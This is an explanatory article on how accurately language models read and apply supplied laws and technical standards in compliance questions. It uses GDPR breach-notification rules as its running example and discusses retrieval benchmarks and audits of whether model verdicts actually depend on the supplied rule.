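# How reliably language models read and apply laws and technical standards supplied to them in compliance work

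## What a compliance question asks of a language model

A compliance question is whether a particular product, document or event satisfies a rule. An engineer may need to know whether a stairwell meets the fire code. A data protection officer may need to know whether the company must report a data leak, and by when. People in these jobs have long answered such questions by looking up the rule and comparing the facts with it. Many of them now give part of that work to a language model by pasting in the regulation or standard, describing the situation and asking for a verdict.

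### Laws, guidance and standards

The rule can come from several kinds of document, and they do not all bind people equally. A statute is a law that a legislature passes. In Britain and the United States, "regulation" usually means the more detailed rules that a minister or agency makes under powers from a statute. In the European Union, however, a regulation is itself a law that applies directly in every member state. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit, normally adopt it together. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, is one example.

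In guidance, an authority explains how it understands the law. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, publishes a good deal of it. Its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023), for example, treat data as lost when ransomware has encrypted the only copy, which few readers would guess from the word "loss" in the GDPR. Regulators tend to follow their own guidance, so a company takes some risk by ignoring it, although a court can disagree with it.

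A technical standard comes from a standards body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and sets requirements for a product, a test or a way of working. Following one is voluntary unless something makes it compulsory, such as a contract or a law that refers to it. For example, Article 43 of the GDPR (EUR-Lex, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) allows outside bodies to certify that a company's handling of data meets approved criteria. Where a country's national accreditation body vets those certifiers, it must do so in accordance with EN-ISO/IEC 17065/2012, a standard for organisations that certify products, processes and services. The standard's requirements bind the certifiers but appear nowhere in the regulation, so a reader who has only the GDPR cannot tell what they are.

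### What the model has in front of it

A language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, each piece a likely continuation of everything before it. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, which adjusts billions of numerical settings inside it. That writing includes a lot of law, so a model can often recite a GDPR article without being given the text. But it reconstructs the article from those settings rather than looking it up, and the EU text, the British version, a law firm's summary and an abandoned draft may all have shaped the result.

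The model's context is the text it can use while producing one answer: the developer's instructions, the user's question, any accompanying documents, and the answer so far. Supplied text is the law, regulation or standard that a person or a search step places in the context as the authority for the answer.

Because rulebooks can run to thousands of pages, many products automatically select which text to give the model. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software splits documents into passages and indexes them. For each question, it searches for passages that seem relevant and places the best matches in the context, and the model answers from those. If the search misses something, the model has to answer without it or fill the gap from training.

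### Article 33 of the GDPR

Article 33 of the GDPR, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, fits on half a page and contains most of what makes compliance questions hard. Its main duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A controller that becomes aware of a personal data breach must notify the supervisory authority (the national data protection regulator) without undue delay and, "where feasible", within 72 hours. If it takes longer, it must give its reasons. Under paragraph 2, a processor, meaning a contractor that handles data on the controller's behalf, must tell the controller without undue delay, but the paragraph sets no limit in hours. Paragraph 3 lists what the controller's notice must contain, paragraph 4 lets the controller send the information in phases, and paragraph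 5 requires it to document every breach, including those it never has to report.

Paragraph 1 also exempts the controller from notifying the authority if the breach is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people's rights and freedoms. Under Recital 85, in the regulation's preamble, the controller must be able to demonstrate that a risk is unlikely, so a company that cannot tell how dangerous a leak is must still notify the authority.

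Article 4(12), some thirty articles earlier, defines a "personal data breach" as a breach of security that leads, accidentally or unlawfully, to the destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. This is wider than the everyday idea of a leak. Someone who accidentally deletes the only copy of a patient's file can cause a breach even if no outsider sees it. The EDPB points out that although every personal data breach is a security incident, many security incidents involve no personal data and fall outside the GDPR.

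Under Article 83(4), the authority can fine a company that misses the duty up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover for the preceding year, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €10 million for any company with a turnover of up to €500 million, and €40 million for one with a turnover of €2 billion. Article 83(5) sets a higher maximum, €20 million or 4%, for other infringements, such as violations of the regulation's basic principles.

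### From the question to the verdict

Suppose that late on Sunday an employee of a travel agency in Lyon emails the wrong person a spreadsheet with the names and passport numbers of 300 customers. Nobody notices until 9 a.m. on Tuesday. On Thursday the compliance officer gives a model the text of Article 33 of the GDPR, describes what happened, and asks whether the agency has to notify anyone and whether it is already late.

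The first step is to find the governing provisions. Article 33 has to be read with Article 4(12), which defines a personal data breach, and Article 55, which settles which authority is competent. Article 34 may also require the agency to tell the customers if the risk to them is high. The index entry for a book chapter, *Article 33 Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, lists further relevant provisions, including the duty of security in Article 32 and the general principle that a controller must be able to show its compliance. Other laws can also apply. *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)*, a practical guide to Articles 33 and 34, gives the example of NIS 2, the EU's cybersecurity directive. A company covered by NIS 2 may have to send a cybersecurity authority a separate notice of the same incident, and neither notice replaces the other.

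The model must then work out from the provisions who must do what, starting when, and with which exceptions. In Article 33, much depends on small words. "Where feasible" makes the 72-hour deadline less strict, though a company that misses it must still explain the delay. "Unless" means that a company that doesn't want to report has the burden of showing that the exception applies.

The model has to get the facts, such as when the agency noticed its mistake and whether the stranger opened the file, from the officer's description and any records it can open. If the officer forgets to mention that the spreadsheet also held medical notes for travellers who need assistance, the model cannot find that out from the law, however well it reads it.

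The rule can be applied only after that. Sending passport numbers to a stranger by mistake is an unauthorised disclosure, so Article 4(12) covers it. The time limit runs from Tuesday, when the agency became aware of the breach, until Friday morning. The exception calls for judgement, but identity thieves can use passport numbers, so the agency would struggle to show that a risk is unlikely.

Finally, the model must state its verdict and cite the source, so that a colleague can check the answer without starting over. Here, the agency must notify the CNIL, the French data protection authority, by Friday morning under Article 33(1), and on Thursday it is not yet late.

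### What supplying the text changes, and what it leaves

Without supplied text, the model has to reconstruct Article 33 from training, and an error in the wording can make the rest of the answer wrong. If the article is in the context, the model can use the exact wording instead of recalling it, and the answer can be checked against the text.

A language model can still get a compliance question wrong when it has been given the text of the rule. The person or search step that supplied the text may have left out something relevant, and the model may misread a condition, misjudge a fact or give a wrong citation. What it learned about the rule in training can also influence its answer, even where the supplied text differs. These errors fall into four kinds, and each needs a different check.

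Suppose the model tells the agency that Article 33(8) gives small businesses five working days, when Article 33 stops at paragraph 5. This is fabrication, which means citing or quoting an authority that does not exist. The most notorious examples are invented court cases, and judges have sanctioned lawyers for citing them in filings. Fabrication is the easiest of the four to catch, because anyone who looks up the citation will see that it isn't there.

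Misgrounding is harder to spot because the cited authority is real but doesn't support the model's claim. For example, if an outside payroll firm caused the leak, the model might cite Article 33(2) for the claim that the firm must notify the regulator within 72 hours. Article 33(2) does deal with contractors, but it requires the firm to notify the controller. A checker who confirms only that the paragraph exists will pass the answer.

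In a misapplication, the model reads the rule correctly but applies it to the facts incorrectly. It might state that the agency has 72 hours from becoming aware, then count from Sunday night, when the email went out, instead of from when the agency became aware. On Thursday it would conclude that the deadline has passed, when the agency actually has until Friday. The agency may then spend Thursday preparing to justify a delay that hasn't happened.

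The last kind, omission, is leaving out a rule, exception or condition that changes the answer, so the reader has no statement of it to check. Suppose the agency had instead lost a securely encrypted laptop, with a full backup at the office, and the model replied that a risk is unlikely and the agency need do nothing. The model may well be right about the risk, but paragraph 5 of Article 33 still requires the agency to document the breach. That rule was in the supplied text. If the agency also had to give notice under NIS 2, which nobody supplied, the model could not have found that duty by reading Article 33, however carefully.

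Researchers have measured how often legal research tools make some of these mistakes. To interpret the error rates, readers need to know what the researchers checked the answers against, because an answer can be wrong about the supplied text, the law, or both.

### Faithfulness and correctness

An answer is faithful if it follows from the supplied text and adds nothing the text does not support. It is correct if it is right in law or, for a technical standard, in engineering. Faithful answers are usually also correct, but an answer about Article 33 can currently be one without the other because the EU is changing that article.

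In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework (Digital Omnibus)* (2025), it would extend the deadline for notifying the authority of a breach to 96 hours and limit the duty to higher-risk incidents. A controller must currently notify unless a risk is unlikely, but under the proposal it would have to do so only if the breach is "likely to result in a high risk" (LexBlog, 2025).

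None of this is law yet. The member governments announced their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks between the institutions can begin only once Parliament settles its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The governments also want 96 hours, Josep Jover noted in early November in Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026), but the 72-hour rule remains in force during the negotiations.

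*General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, adds the Commission's proposed amendments to the text of the GDPR and highlights them in blue. If someone copies a text like this into a prompt as plain text, the highlighting is lost and the proposed wording looks the same as the current wording.

Suppose the Lyon agency's officer supplies a merged text of this kind by mistake. The model answers that the agency has 96 hours, until Saturday morning, which is faithful to the supplied text but wrong under the rule in force. If the agency files on Saturday without giving reasons for the delay, it breaks that rule. The draft's notification threshold could do more damage than its deadline. Suppose the spreadsheet had held only names and travel dates, enough to pose some risk to the customers but not a high one. The current text requires a notice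 to the authority in that case and the draft does not, so a model that followed the draft faithfully would answer that the agency didn't need to notify the authority.

The same gap can arise even when the text is current. After leaving the EU, the United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR, which the government's legislation site publishes as *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Its Article 33 has the same 72 hours and the same exception, but the notice goes to "the Commissioner", Britain's data protection regulator. A model that follows this version faithfully will tell a French travel agency to notify the wrong country's authority, and the officer may not notice because the title still has the EU regulation's number.

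A correct answer can also be unfaithful to the text the model was given. A model given the 96-hour draft may still reply "72 hours" because that figure is so common in its training data. The reply is correct today only by luck, since the draft is not yet law. If the amendment becomes law and the officer supplies the new text, a model that still answers from its training data will give an outdated answer even though the right rule is in its context. A test that scored only correctness in 2026 would have missed this problem, because it would have counted "72 hours" as a success.

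A reviewer can check an answer's faithfulness by comparing it with the supplied text. To check its correctness, the reviewer needs to know which law is in force at the relevant time and place, and whether the supplied text included all of it.

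## Assembling the complete and current rule text

Before a model can answer a compliance question, someone has to decide how much of the law to give it. They can paste in the whole regulation or only the articles they think matter, or they can use a search step to select the text.

### How much text to supply

Someone who pastes in the whole instrument is unlikely to leave out a relevant provision from it. The GDPR fills 88 pages of the EU's Official Journal, which current models can read at once, so the Lyon agency's compliance officer could supply all of it without knowing in advance that Article 4(12) defines a breach. But the rules on a subject are often spread over many documents, and extra text can make the answer worse even when it fits within the model's input limit.

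Ju and Lee (2026), in *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering*, measured this effect using questions on Korean research funding and a mid-sized open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B. They first gave the model only the provisions that each question needed, so it had no wrong provisions to cite. Then they filled the input up to ten passages with provisions one cross-reference away, which look relevant but aren't part of the answer. With these added, about 18% of the model's citations were to the wrong provisions, and the share of its claims that matched the reference answer fell from 48% to 41%. A whole regulation contains many more such provisions than this ten-passage input. A stronger model might make fewer errors, but Ju and Lee did not repeat this test on one.

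Pasting in selected articles keeps the input short, and a reviewer can read everything the model was given. This works well if the person choosing the articles already knows which provisions apply, but that is often part of what the model is being asked. An officer who pastes in only Article 33, for example, leaves out the definition of a breach.

A search step can cover thousands of pages, but it can miss relevant text, and its results can depend on settings the user barely notices. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) put 24 questions about US state unemployment insurance law to Lexis+ AI, a commercial legal research product, once as a survey of all the states and once with three states at a time. Half of the answers changed, and accuracy was 66% in the full survey and 83% with three states at a time. The sample is small, but a user who ran only the full survey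 would not have known that the same product could give a different answer.

### Citation closure

However the text is chosen, it must contain every provision the answer depends on. This set is the citation closure of the question, and a reader finds it by following every relevant cross-reference and delegation. A delegation is a clause that leaves some details to another document, as when a statute lets a minister set the amounts.

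Assembling the rule text starts with the governing provision. The next step is to list the provisions it refers to, the defined terms it uses and the documents it delegates to, and to keep those that could change the answer. The same step is then repeated for each item kept, until a round adds nothing new. For the Lyon agency, the first round adds Articles 4(12) and 55, but the GDPR doesn't name the French authority, the CNIL. Article 51 leaves each member state to set up its own authority, and France designates the CNIL in its Data Protection Act of 1978, so even the address on the notice depends on a law outside the GDPR.

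The hard part is deciding which links are relevant. Article 4(12) uses the term "personal data", which has its own definition, but that definition adds little here because passport numbers are clearly personal data. Someone who followed every link would end up with most of the regulation.

### RegOps-Bench

Ju and Lee built RegOps-Bench, published in May 2026, to test whether search systems can find such sets. It covers the rules on how Korean institutions may spend government research money. Its 12 documents belong to five tiers of authority: statutes, the decrees that carry them out, ministerial rules, administrative notices and a manual for practitioners. One answer may need an obligation from the statute, a condition from the decree and a figure from a notice. Seven of the documents contain the funding rules, and two on value added tax cover the related tax questions. The other three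 are decoys, with similar vocabulary but no legal bearing on the questions.

The 12 documents contain 718 articles and about 478,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read. Ju and Lee turned them into a network of 2,572 provisions and other units, joined by 3,942 links. Their software finds the links by matching the stock phrases of Korean legislation, so "as prescribed by the Presidential Decree" produces a delegation link. Each link's type shows whether one provision is part of another, refers to it, delegates to it, fills in its details, defines a term for it or requires a form. A search can then follow the delegations and ignore the links that only show which paragraph belongs to which article. Ju and Lee expect the extraction to be harder in legal systems with less formulaic wording, such as those that rely heavily on case law.

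Four fixed rules determine which provisions count as the right set for a question:

- Start from the document that controls the subject, which is usually the standards on the use of research funds.
- Add the parallel provisions for other kinds of institution where they apply, and any provisions that a rule incorporates by reference.
- If the question turns on an exception, add the clause on prior approval.
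- If it involves a penalty, add the provisions on settling accounts and on disqualification.

These rules fit only this body of law. A version for the GDPR would need its own rules, perhaps including one that adds Article 34 whenever Article 33 applies.

Of the 231 questions, 56 come from the official FAQ of a Korean research-funding institute. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, generated the other 175 from those, and Ju and Lee then filtered the generated questions. They sorted all 231 into four levels by the structure of the law each question depends on. The last two columns below give the share of questions for which the first ten search results included every required provision. RefWalk is Ju and Lee's own method, and semantic search picks passages that seem closest in meaning to the question.

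| Level | What the question involves | Questions | Average provisions needed | Complete set, RefWalk | Complete set, semantic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One provision, no condition | 48 | 1.3 | 90% | 85% |
| 2 | A condition, or at least two provisions | 81 | 2.2 | 59% | 48% |
| 3 | Several documents, or at least four provisions | 45 | 5.7 | 20% | 13% |
| 4 | A condition, combined with several documents or a penalty, for example | 57 | 6.1 | 11% | 5% |

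At level 4, even the better method found the complete set for only 6 of the 57 questions, so the model would have had to answer the other 51 from incomplete legal text.

### How RefWalk follows references

RefWalk first has a language model reduce the question to its topic and conditions, such as who is acting, when, and how much money is involved. It then builds three queries: the original question, the topic and conditions alone, and both together. The combined query fetches 50 candidate provisions. The software takes up to ten of these and adds any provisions one cross-reference or delegation away. It multiplies the score of each added provision by 0.7 because the provision is indirect evidence.

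A second model ranks the candidates separately for each of the three queries, and each provision keeps its best result:

score = the highest of 1 / (60 + rank) across the three queries

Ju and Lee use the highest of a provision's three query scores because a provision deep in a chain may match the abstract topic well but share few words with the question. For example, a provision that ranks 1st for one query and 40th for the other two scores 1/61, which beats the 1/65 of a provision that ranks 5th for all three. If RefWalk added up the three scores, as a common method does, the second provision would win by 0.046 to 0.036. Using the maximum instead of the sum raised the share of required provisions found by less than one percentage point overall, but by almost eight points at level 3. The software also reduces the scores of passages from the manual, so that the law itself usually ranks above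 it.

The model has to answer by filling in a form organised by rule. It names a provision and lists the claims that rest on it beneath it, so it can't write a paragraph first and look for citations afterwards.

RefWalk found 64% of the required provisions in its first ten results. Semantic search with a second ranking step found 58%, and the more elaborate PIKE-RAG, LightRAG and HippoRAG-2 found 55%, 45% and 43%. LightRAG and HippoRAG-2 also build networks, but they use entities mentioned in the text and generic relations, and both did worse than plain semantic search. Adding the typed legal links to the semantic search raised its result by about three percentage points. RefWalk follows only one link from each starting provision, while the chains at levels 3 and 4 average about three links, which may explain part of what it misses.

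With Qwen3.6-35B and the same search results, the form raised the share of citations that were right from 57% to 68%, but the share of required provisions that the model cited fell from 56% to 54%. Ju and Lee accept this tradeoff because they consider a false citation more dangerous than a missing one. That is debatable for compliance work, because a reviewer can catch a wrong citation by looking it up but has nothing to look up if the answer omits the duty to document a breach. The form also can't guarantee that a provision supports the claims listed under it.

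The official FAQ questions suggest that everyday work may be somewhat easier than the results at the hardest levels imply. Only 13% of them needed more than one document, compared with 32% of the generated questions. RefWalk's combined citation score was above 50 out of 100 on the 20 FAQ questions at levels 3 and 4, but about 30 on the generated questions at those levels.

Ju and Lee also tried the methods on 100 questions about HIPAA, the US law on health information. Every method found at least 90% of the required provisions. Simple keyword search found 94%, and LightRAG found all of them, compared with 45% on the Korean rules. When all the scores are this close to the maximum, the test can hardly separate a good method from a mediocre one. The HIPAA rules in this test have a flat structure, so the wording of a question usually leads straight to the rule that answers it. A vendor's high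 score on such a test is therefore weak evidence of how its product will handle a statute that refers the reader to a decree and then to a notice.

### When the answer key is wrong

All of these scores depend on the answer key. Four Korean practitioners checked the keys for 60 of the RegOps-Bench questions. For 12 questions, at least two of them thought the key included unnecessary provisions, but no two agreed that a provision was missing from any key. Some of the provisions RefWalk appeared to miss may therefore be ones that a practitioner would also have left out.

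Afane and colleagues found the opposite fault in an answer key that government lawyers had written. The key is the US Department of Labor's annual comparison of state unemployment insurance laws, which takes a team of attorneys more than six months to compile. An earlier benchmark, LaborBench, uses it to grade answers to 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a state has a particular rule. In March 2026 Afane and colleagues reported that STARA, a statutory research tool that some of them had helped to build, scored 83% on the benchmark, against 64% for Lexis+ AI and 58% for Westlaw AI, which are both commercial tools. STARA attaches to each section of a code the definitions, cross-references and parent provisions needed to read it, so it does part of the citation closure before anyone asks a question.

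STARA answered "yes" 181 times where the answer key had "no". The researchers read the law in each case and found that STARA was right in 135 of them, because the government's compilation had missed a provision. For example, the compilation omitted a West Virginia provision that allows officials to recover overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits. Of the other 46 answers, 44 were reasoning errors and two cited the wrong state's law. Correcting the key raised STARA's accuracy to 92%.

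An answer key written by experts contains only what those experts found, so a system that correctly finds more loses marks. STARA's 92% still isn't comparable with the commercial tools' scores, because the researchers corrected the key in full only for STARA. On three sample questions, 3 of Lexis+ AI's 8 apparent false positives were also correct, as were 5 of Westlaw AI's 47. The check also started from disagreements between STARA and the government lawyers, so a provision that both had missed would still count as a correct "no". A company that tests a tool on its own past cases should have a lawyer read every disagreement with the key and a sample of the agreements.

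The company also needs to record which kinds of document the key covers. STARA missed 69 rules that the key listed. Some were in regulations or administrative policy in states such as Utah, Oregon and Nevada, but STARA had searched only statutes. Others had unusual wording, and a keyword filter meant to reduce computing costs had removed them before they reached the model.

### Amendments, dates and drafts

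Many of STARA's 44 reasoning errors involved old rules that were still printed in the code. Michigan's code, for instance, contains a formula that sets the weekly benefit at 67% of a worker's average after-tax wage, but only for benefit years that began before October 2000. STARA's answer gave this formula as the state's method and mentioned the date, but the formula no longer applies to new claims.

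Legislators usually change a law by passing another one that lists edits to it, such as a replacement for one paragraph of an article. Publishers then merge the edits into a consolidated text, which is the convenient version to give a model. Consolidated texts on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, have no legal force, and the authentic wording in the Official Journal prevails if the two differ.

A law can also be in force before anyone has to follow it. The GDPR entered into force in May 2016 but applied only from 25 May 2018, so a company that leaked customer data in 2017 did not yet have to notify anyone under Article 33. In Britain, a section of an Act may have no effect until a minister makes regulations to bring it into force. The relevant version is normally the one that applied when the event happened, and an amending law may contain transitional provisions for cases that span the change.

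The Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's 2025 proposal to relax Article 33, shows that many versions of one article can circulate at once. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* reports that the EU's data protection bodies supported the longer deadline and the higher threshold in a joint opinion of 10 February 2026. For its *Ranking*, the privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments that members of the European Parliament had tabled to the proposal's data protection and online privacy rules. In early December 2026, Parliament's own negotiations were on hold because its largest group, the European People's Party, was split, according to *Digital Omnibus* by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv. Any final text will also need formal adoption and, as Diario Sabemos points out, its own dates for entry into force and application. Until it applies, companies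 must follow the current Article 33.

Even someone preparing for the change needs to know which draft they have. The Commission's proposal and the governments' version both contain the 96-hour deadline, but the Commission would have companies send the report to a single entry point for the whole EU, while the governments want a national one in each country (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). A model using the Commission's draft to describe the governments' version would give the correct deadline but name the wrong place to send the report.

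The Commission's version would also enlarge the citation closure. The EU would adopt a common list of circumstances in which a breach is likely to pose a high risk, and would review it at least every three years. A company that relied on the new threshold would need the current edition of that list as well as Article 33. It would still have to document every breach.

### Why standards are hard to supply

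Most laws are free to read online, but standards bodies fund much of their work by selling copies of their standards. A single standard can cost more than a hundred euros, and it usually lists other standards needed to apply it, so following these references may mean another purchase at each step. Buying a copy doesn't necessarily give a company the right to upload it to a model provider's servers.

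The model also needs the right edition of each standard. Standards bodies revise their documents every few years and amend them in between, often under the same number. A dated reference means one specific edition, while an undated one normally means the latest, including its amendments. Article 43 of the GDPR has a dated reference to EN-ISO/IEC 17065/2012, which would still apply after a new edition came out, until legislators changed it. US federal regulations likewise incorporate a specific edition, which can be decades old. A company that buys the newest edition may therefore give the model the wrong one.

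Courts in the United States and Europe have had to decide whether the public may read standards that have become part of the law. In *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress International* (2002), a US federal appeals court held that a privately written building code lost its copyright protection as law once two Texas towns had enacted it, so a resident could post it online. The court distinguished this from a law that merely refers to an outside standard. In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), another federal appeals court ruled that a nonprofit could post standards that regulations incorporate by reference, because its non-commercial copying was fair use. The publishers kept their copyright, and the ruling doesn't settle what a company selling a compliance tool may do with the standards.

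The EU Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that harmonised standards, which European bodies write at the Commission's request to support EU legislation, are part of EU law. In *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (2022), which concerned ISO methods for measuring cigarette emissions, it held that a standard not published in the Official Journal can't bind the general public, although it can bind companies that have access to the official text. In *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety, and annulled the Commission's refusal to release them. That case concerned access to documents the Commission held and did not decide that anyone may copy harmonised standards freely, so a company still has to check whether it may copy one before putting it into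 a search index.

### A checklist for the source set

- Write down when the event happened and which country's law applies before looking for any text.
- Take each law from an official source, and record the date of the version and the date from which it applies.
- Keep drafts and merged comparison texts in a separate folder, labelled with who proposed them and when.
- From the governing provision, follow every definition, cross-reference and delegation that could change the answer, until a round adds nothing new.
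- Look below the statute for decrees, regulations, notices and guidance, and beside it for other laws that cover the same event.
- Search separately for exceptions, for duties that remain when an exception applies, and for penalties.
- For each standard, record the edition and its amendments, and check whether the law's reference is dated.
- Check that the licence allows the company to give the standard to the model.
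- Save the exact text that the model received, including whatever a search step selected.
- List any document that could not be obtained, and put that list next to the verdict.

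## Testing whether the answer depends on the supplied rule

A model can have the complete, current rule in its context and still reach its verdict without using it. Suppose a rule requires a company to delete customer data within 90 days, and the company has kept some for 400. Anyone familiar with privacy fines could guess that this is a violation without reading the rule. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to describe a fault in guard models, which screen text for prohibited content. A guard model flags the case correctly, but it also does so when the rule is unrelated or missing.

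Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model relies on the supplied rule. An ordinary test pairs each case with its real rule, so a model that has learned what violations usually look like can score as well as one that reads the rule. Their verdicts differ when a rule is unusual or has recently changed. A tester can tell the two apart by keeping the facts fixed, changing the rule and measuring how often the verdict changes, which is called rule sensitivity.

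### The October 2026 audit

In October, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, ran this test on five models in 20 domains, including the GDPR, the EU AI Act, rules on money laundering, and the policies of platforms such as GitHub and Reddit. Each model received a rule and a description of a case. The four general-purpose models had to answer with one word, "Compliant" or "Non-compliant". The fifth, a guard model called Llama Guard 3, had to answer "safe" or "unsafe", which the researchers counted as compliant or non-compliant. The researchers then repeated the question with three edits to the rule:

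- **Delete:** they left the rule blank.
- **Swap:** they replaced it with a rule from another domain, chosen at random, so a case about a data leak might come with a rule about cryptocurrency.
- **Negate:** they changed "must" and "shall" to "must not" and "shall not". They skipped this edit where a rule contained neither word, which excluded three domains entirely.

For each edit they compared two verdicts. If d is the description of the case, R the real rule, R′ the edited rule and V the model's verdict, then:

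OCS = 1 if V(d, R′) differs from V(d, R), and 0 if it does not

A model's rule sensitivity is its average Output Compliance Sensitivity (OCS) over many cases, so an average of 0.08 means that 8% of the verdicts changed. The sample had 3,946 cases, and in most domains half were violations.

| Model | Accuracy with the rule | Accuracy without it | Verdicts changed by deleting | By swapping | By negating |
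|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.3% | 90.7% | 5.2% | 11.8% | 13.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.9% | 91.4% | 6.4% | 7.9% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90.9% | 87.5% | 6.1% | 9.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 90.3% | 91.6% | 7.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 50.0% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

Across all three edits, the four general-purpose models changed their verdicts in about 7 to 9% of cases, which is very low. A reader relying only on the supplied text would have little reason to say that a leaked customer list violates a rule about cryptocurrency. Since about half the cases were violations, such a reader would probably change the verdict in about half of the swaps.

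Llama Guard 3 failed differently, answering "compliant" almost every time, which made it about as accurate as a coin toss. Its developers trained it to sort messages into 14 fixed categories of harmful content, such as violent crime, and Sadhu and colleagues put a regulatory rule where those categories normally go. The result is little evidence about models trained for compliance work, but it suggests that pasting a regulation into an ordinary safety filter may not produce a reliable compliance checker.

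The measure counts any change of verdict, whether or not the new verdict is right. When the researchers deleted the rule, Mistral-7B changed 120 correct verdicts to wrong ones, but its accuracy rose because it changed more than 120 wrong verdicts to correct ones.

### Why the rule made so little difference

Much of the explanation lies in the cases, which come from the dataset described in *OmniCompliance-100K* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026). The researchers split 74 regulations and policies into 12,985 rules. An AI agent then searched the web for real cases under each rule and summarised the background and outcome of the 106,009 it kept. Three doctoral students scored the match between rule and case in a sample of 2,220, giving an average of 92%. But even a well-matched case can be easy to judge without the rule.

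One example in the dataset pairs the EU AI Act's ban on live biometric identification by police in public places with ROBORDER, an EU-funded border surveillance project. According to the background summary, strict guidelines limited the technology to exceptional cases, "avoiding prohibited law enforcement in internal public spaces". A model can guess the verdict from that phrase without knowing what the ban covers.

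In their August study, Sadhu and colleagues checked how common such clues are by training a simple program on word counts alone. They measured how often it ranked a compliant case above a violation, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.90 with the rule and 0.93 without it. They had already removed the outcome from each case, so the clues were in the description of the events. Four of the seven public compliance benchmarks they examined were this easy to solve from the vocabulary.

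Low rule sensitivity on these cases therefore doesn't prove that a model can't use a rule. Sadhu and colleagues looked separately at the cases that each model got right with the rule and wrong without it. Each general-purpose model had 94 to 187 such cases, or 2 to 5% of the sample, and swapping the rule changed 73 to 78% of the verdicts on them. Llama Guard had 49 such cases, and swapping the rule changed its verdict on all of them.

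The way the researchers chose the cases explains much of the increase, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that the models use the rule when they need it. They kept only cases in which removing the rule changes the verdict, and swapping in another rule also removes the right one. Even if the new verdicts were unrelated to the old ones, 67 to 72% of the general models' verdicts would have changed by chance. Only Llama-3.1-8B was clearly above its own chance figure. Llama Guard's chance figure was 100%, so its perfect score is not evidence that it used the rule.

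Negating the rule is a harder test because it reverses the duty but keeps the subject the same. It changed only 33 to 52% of these verdicts in the general-purpose models. The figures are rough because there were only 31 to 53 cases per model, but they suggest that a model can depend on having a relevant rule without closely following what it requires.

Rule sensitivity was higher on other material. Llama-3.3-70B, the only model the researchers tried on it, changed 26% of its verdicts on tasks from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests, and 32% on ContractNLI, where the model judges whether a contract supports or contradicts a statement. It was only 50% accurate on LegalBench, so some of the changes may have been guesses. The ContractNLI result is more convincing because the model was 79% accurate, but the researchers treated the statement as the rule, so each edit changed the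 question itself. A company can't assume that a figure from one kind of document will hold for its own documents.

The audit has other limits. The standard prompt cut each rule after 300 characters. In Article 33(1) of the GDPR, the 300th character falls inside the word "unlikely", so a model would have seen that there was an exception but not what it was. Dataset entries can also begin with the law's name and headings, which leaves less room for the rule. All five models date from 2024 and are small by current standards, and they had to give their verdicts without reasoning first.

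In a second prompt, the researchers supplied the whole rule and told the models to copy the most relevant clause before giving a verdict. On the cases where Llama-3.3-70B's verdict had never changed, this did not make any model significantly more accurate, and Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell by 2.8 percentage points. The Llama models had little room to improve, though, because they were already about 92% accurate on these cases. The researchers measured only accuracy here, so they did not find out whether quoting made the verdicts depend more on the rule.

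### Tests in which the rule decides the answer

A better test uses cases that nobody can judge without the rule. For their August study, Sadhu and colleagues wrote 200 sets of two rules and two scenarios. One rule might require a company to delete records within 90 days, and the other to keep them for at least 90. If one company deletes its records after 60 days and another after 400, each company complies with one rule and violates the other. Judging a case requires both the rule and the scenario, and the word-counting program scored exactly 0.5.

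A general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters did no better when it had to answer in one word. When the researchers let it reason step by step, it got all four combinations right in 74% of the sets, compared with the 6% expected from guessing. They tested this on only 40 sets with one prompt, but the result suggests that the October audit would have found higher rule sensitivity if the models had been allowed to reason.

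Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, also tested guard models whose users supply the rules. They took conversations that violated one rule on a list and removed only that rule from the list, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it could reason first. DynaGuard-8B, which its developers trained to apply user-supplied rules, switched in only 36%.

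Li and colleagues then built their own guard, LPG, which cites the rule behind each verdict. When Sadhu and colleagues tested it in August, LPG correctly identified the governing rule's position in the list 91 to 95% of the time. But when they replaced that rule with one that permitted the same conduct, LPG changed its verdict in only 7% of cases. A correct citation is therefore weak evidence that the verdict depends on the cited rule, even in a system that ties each claim to a provision.

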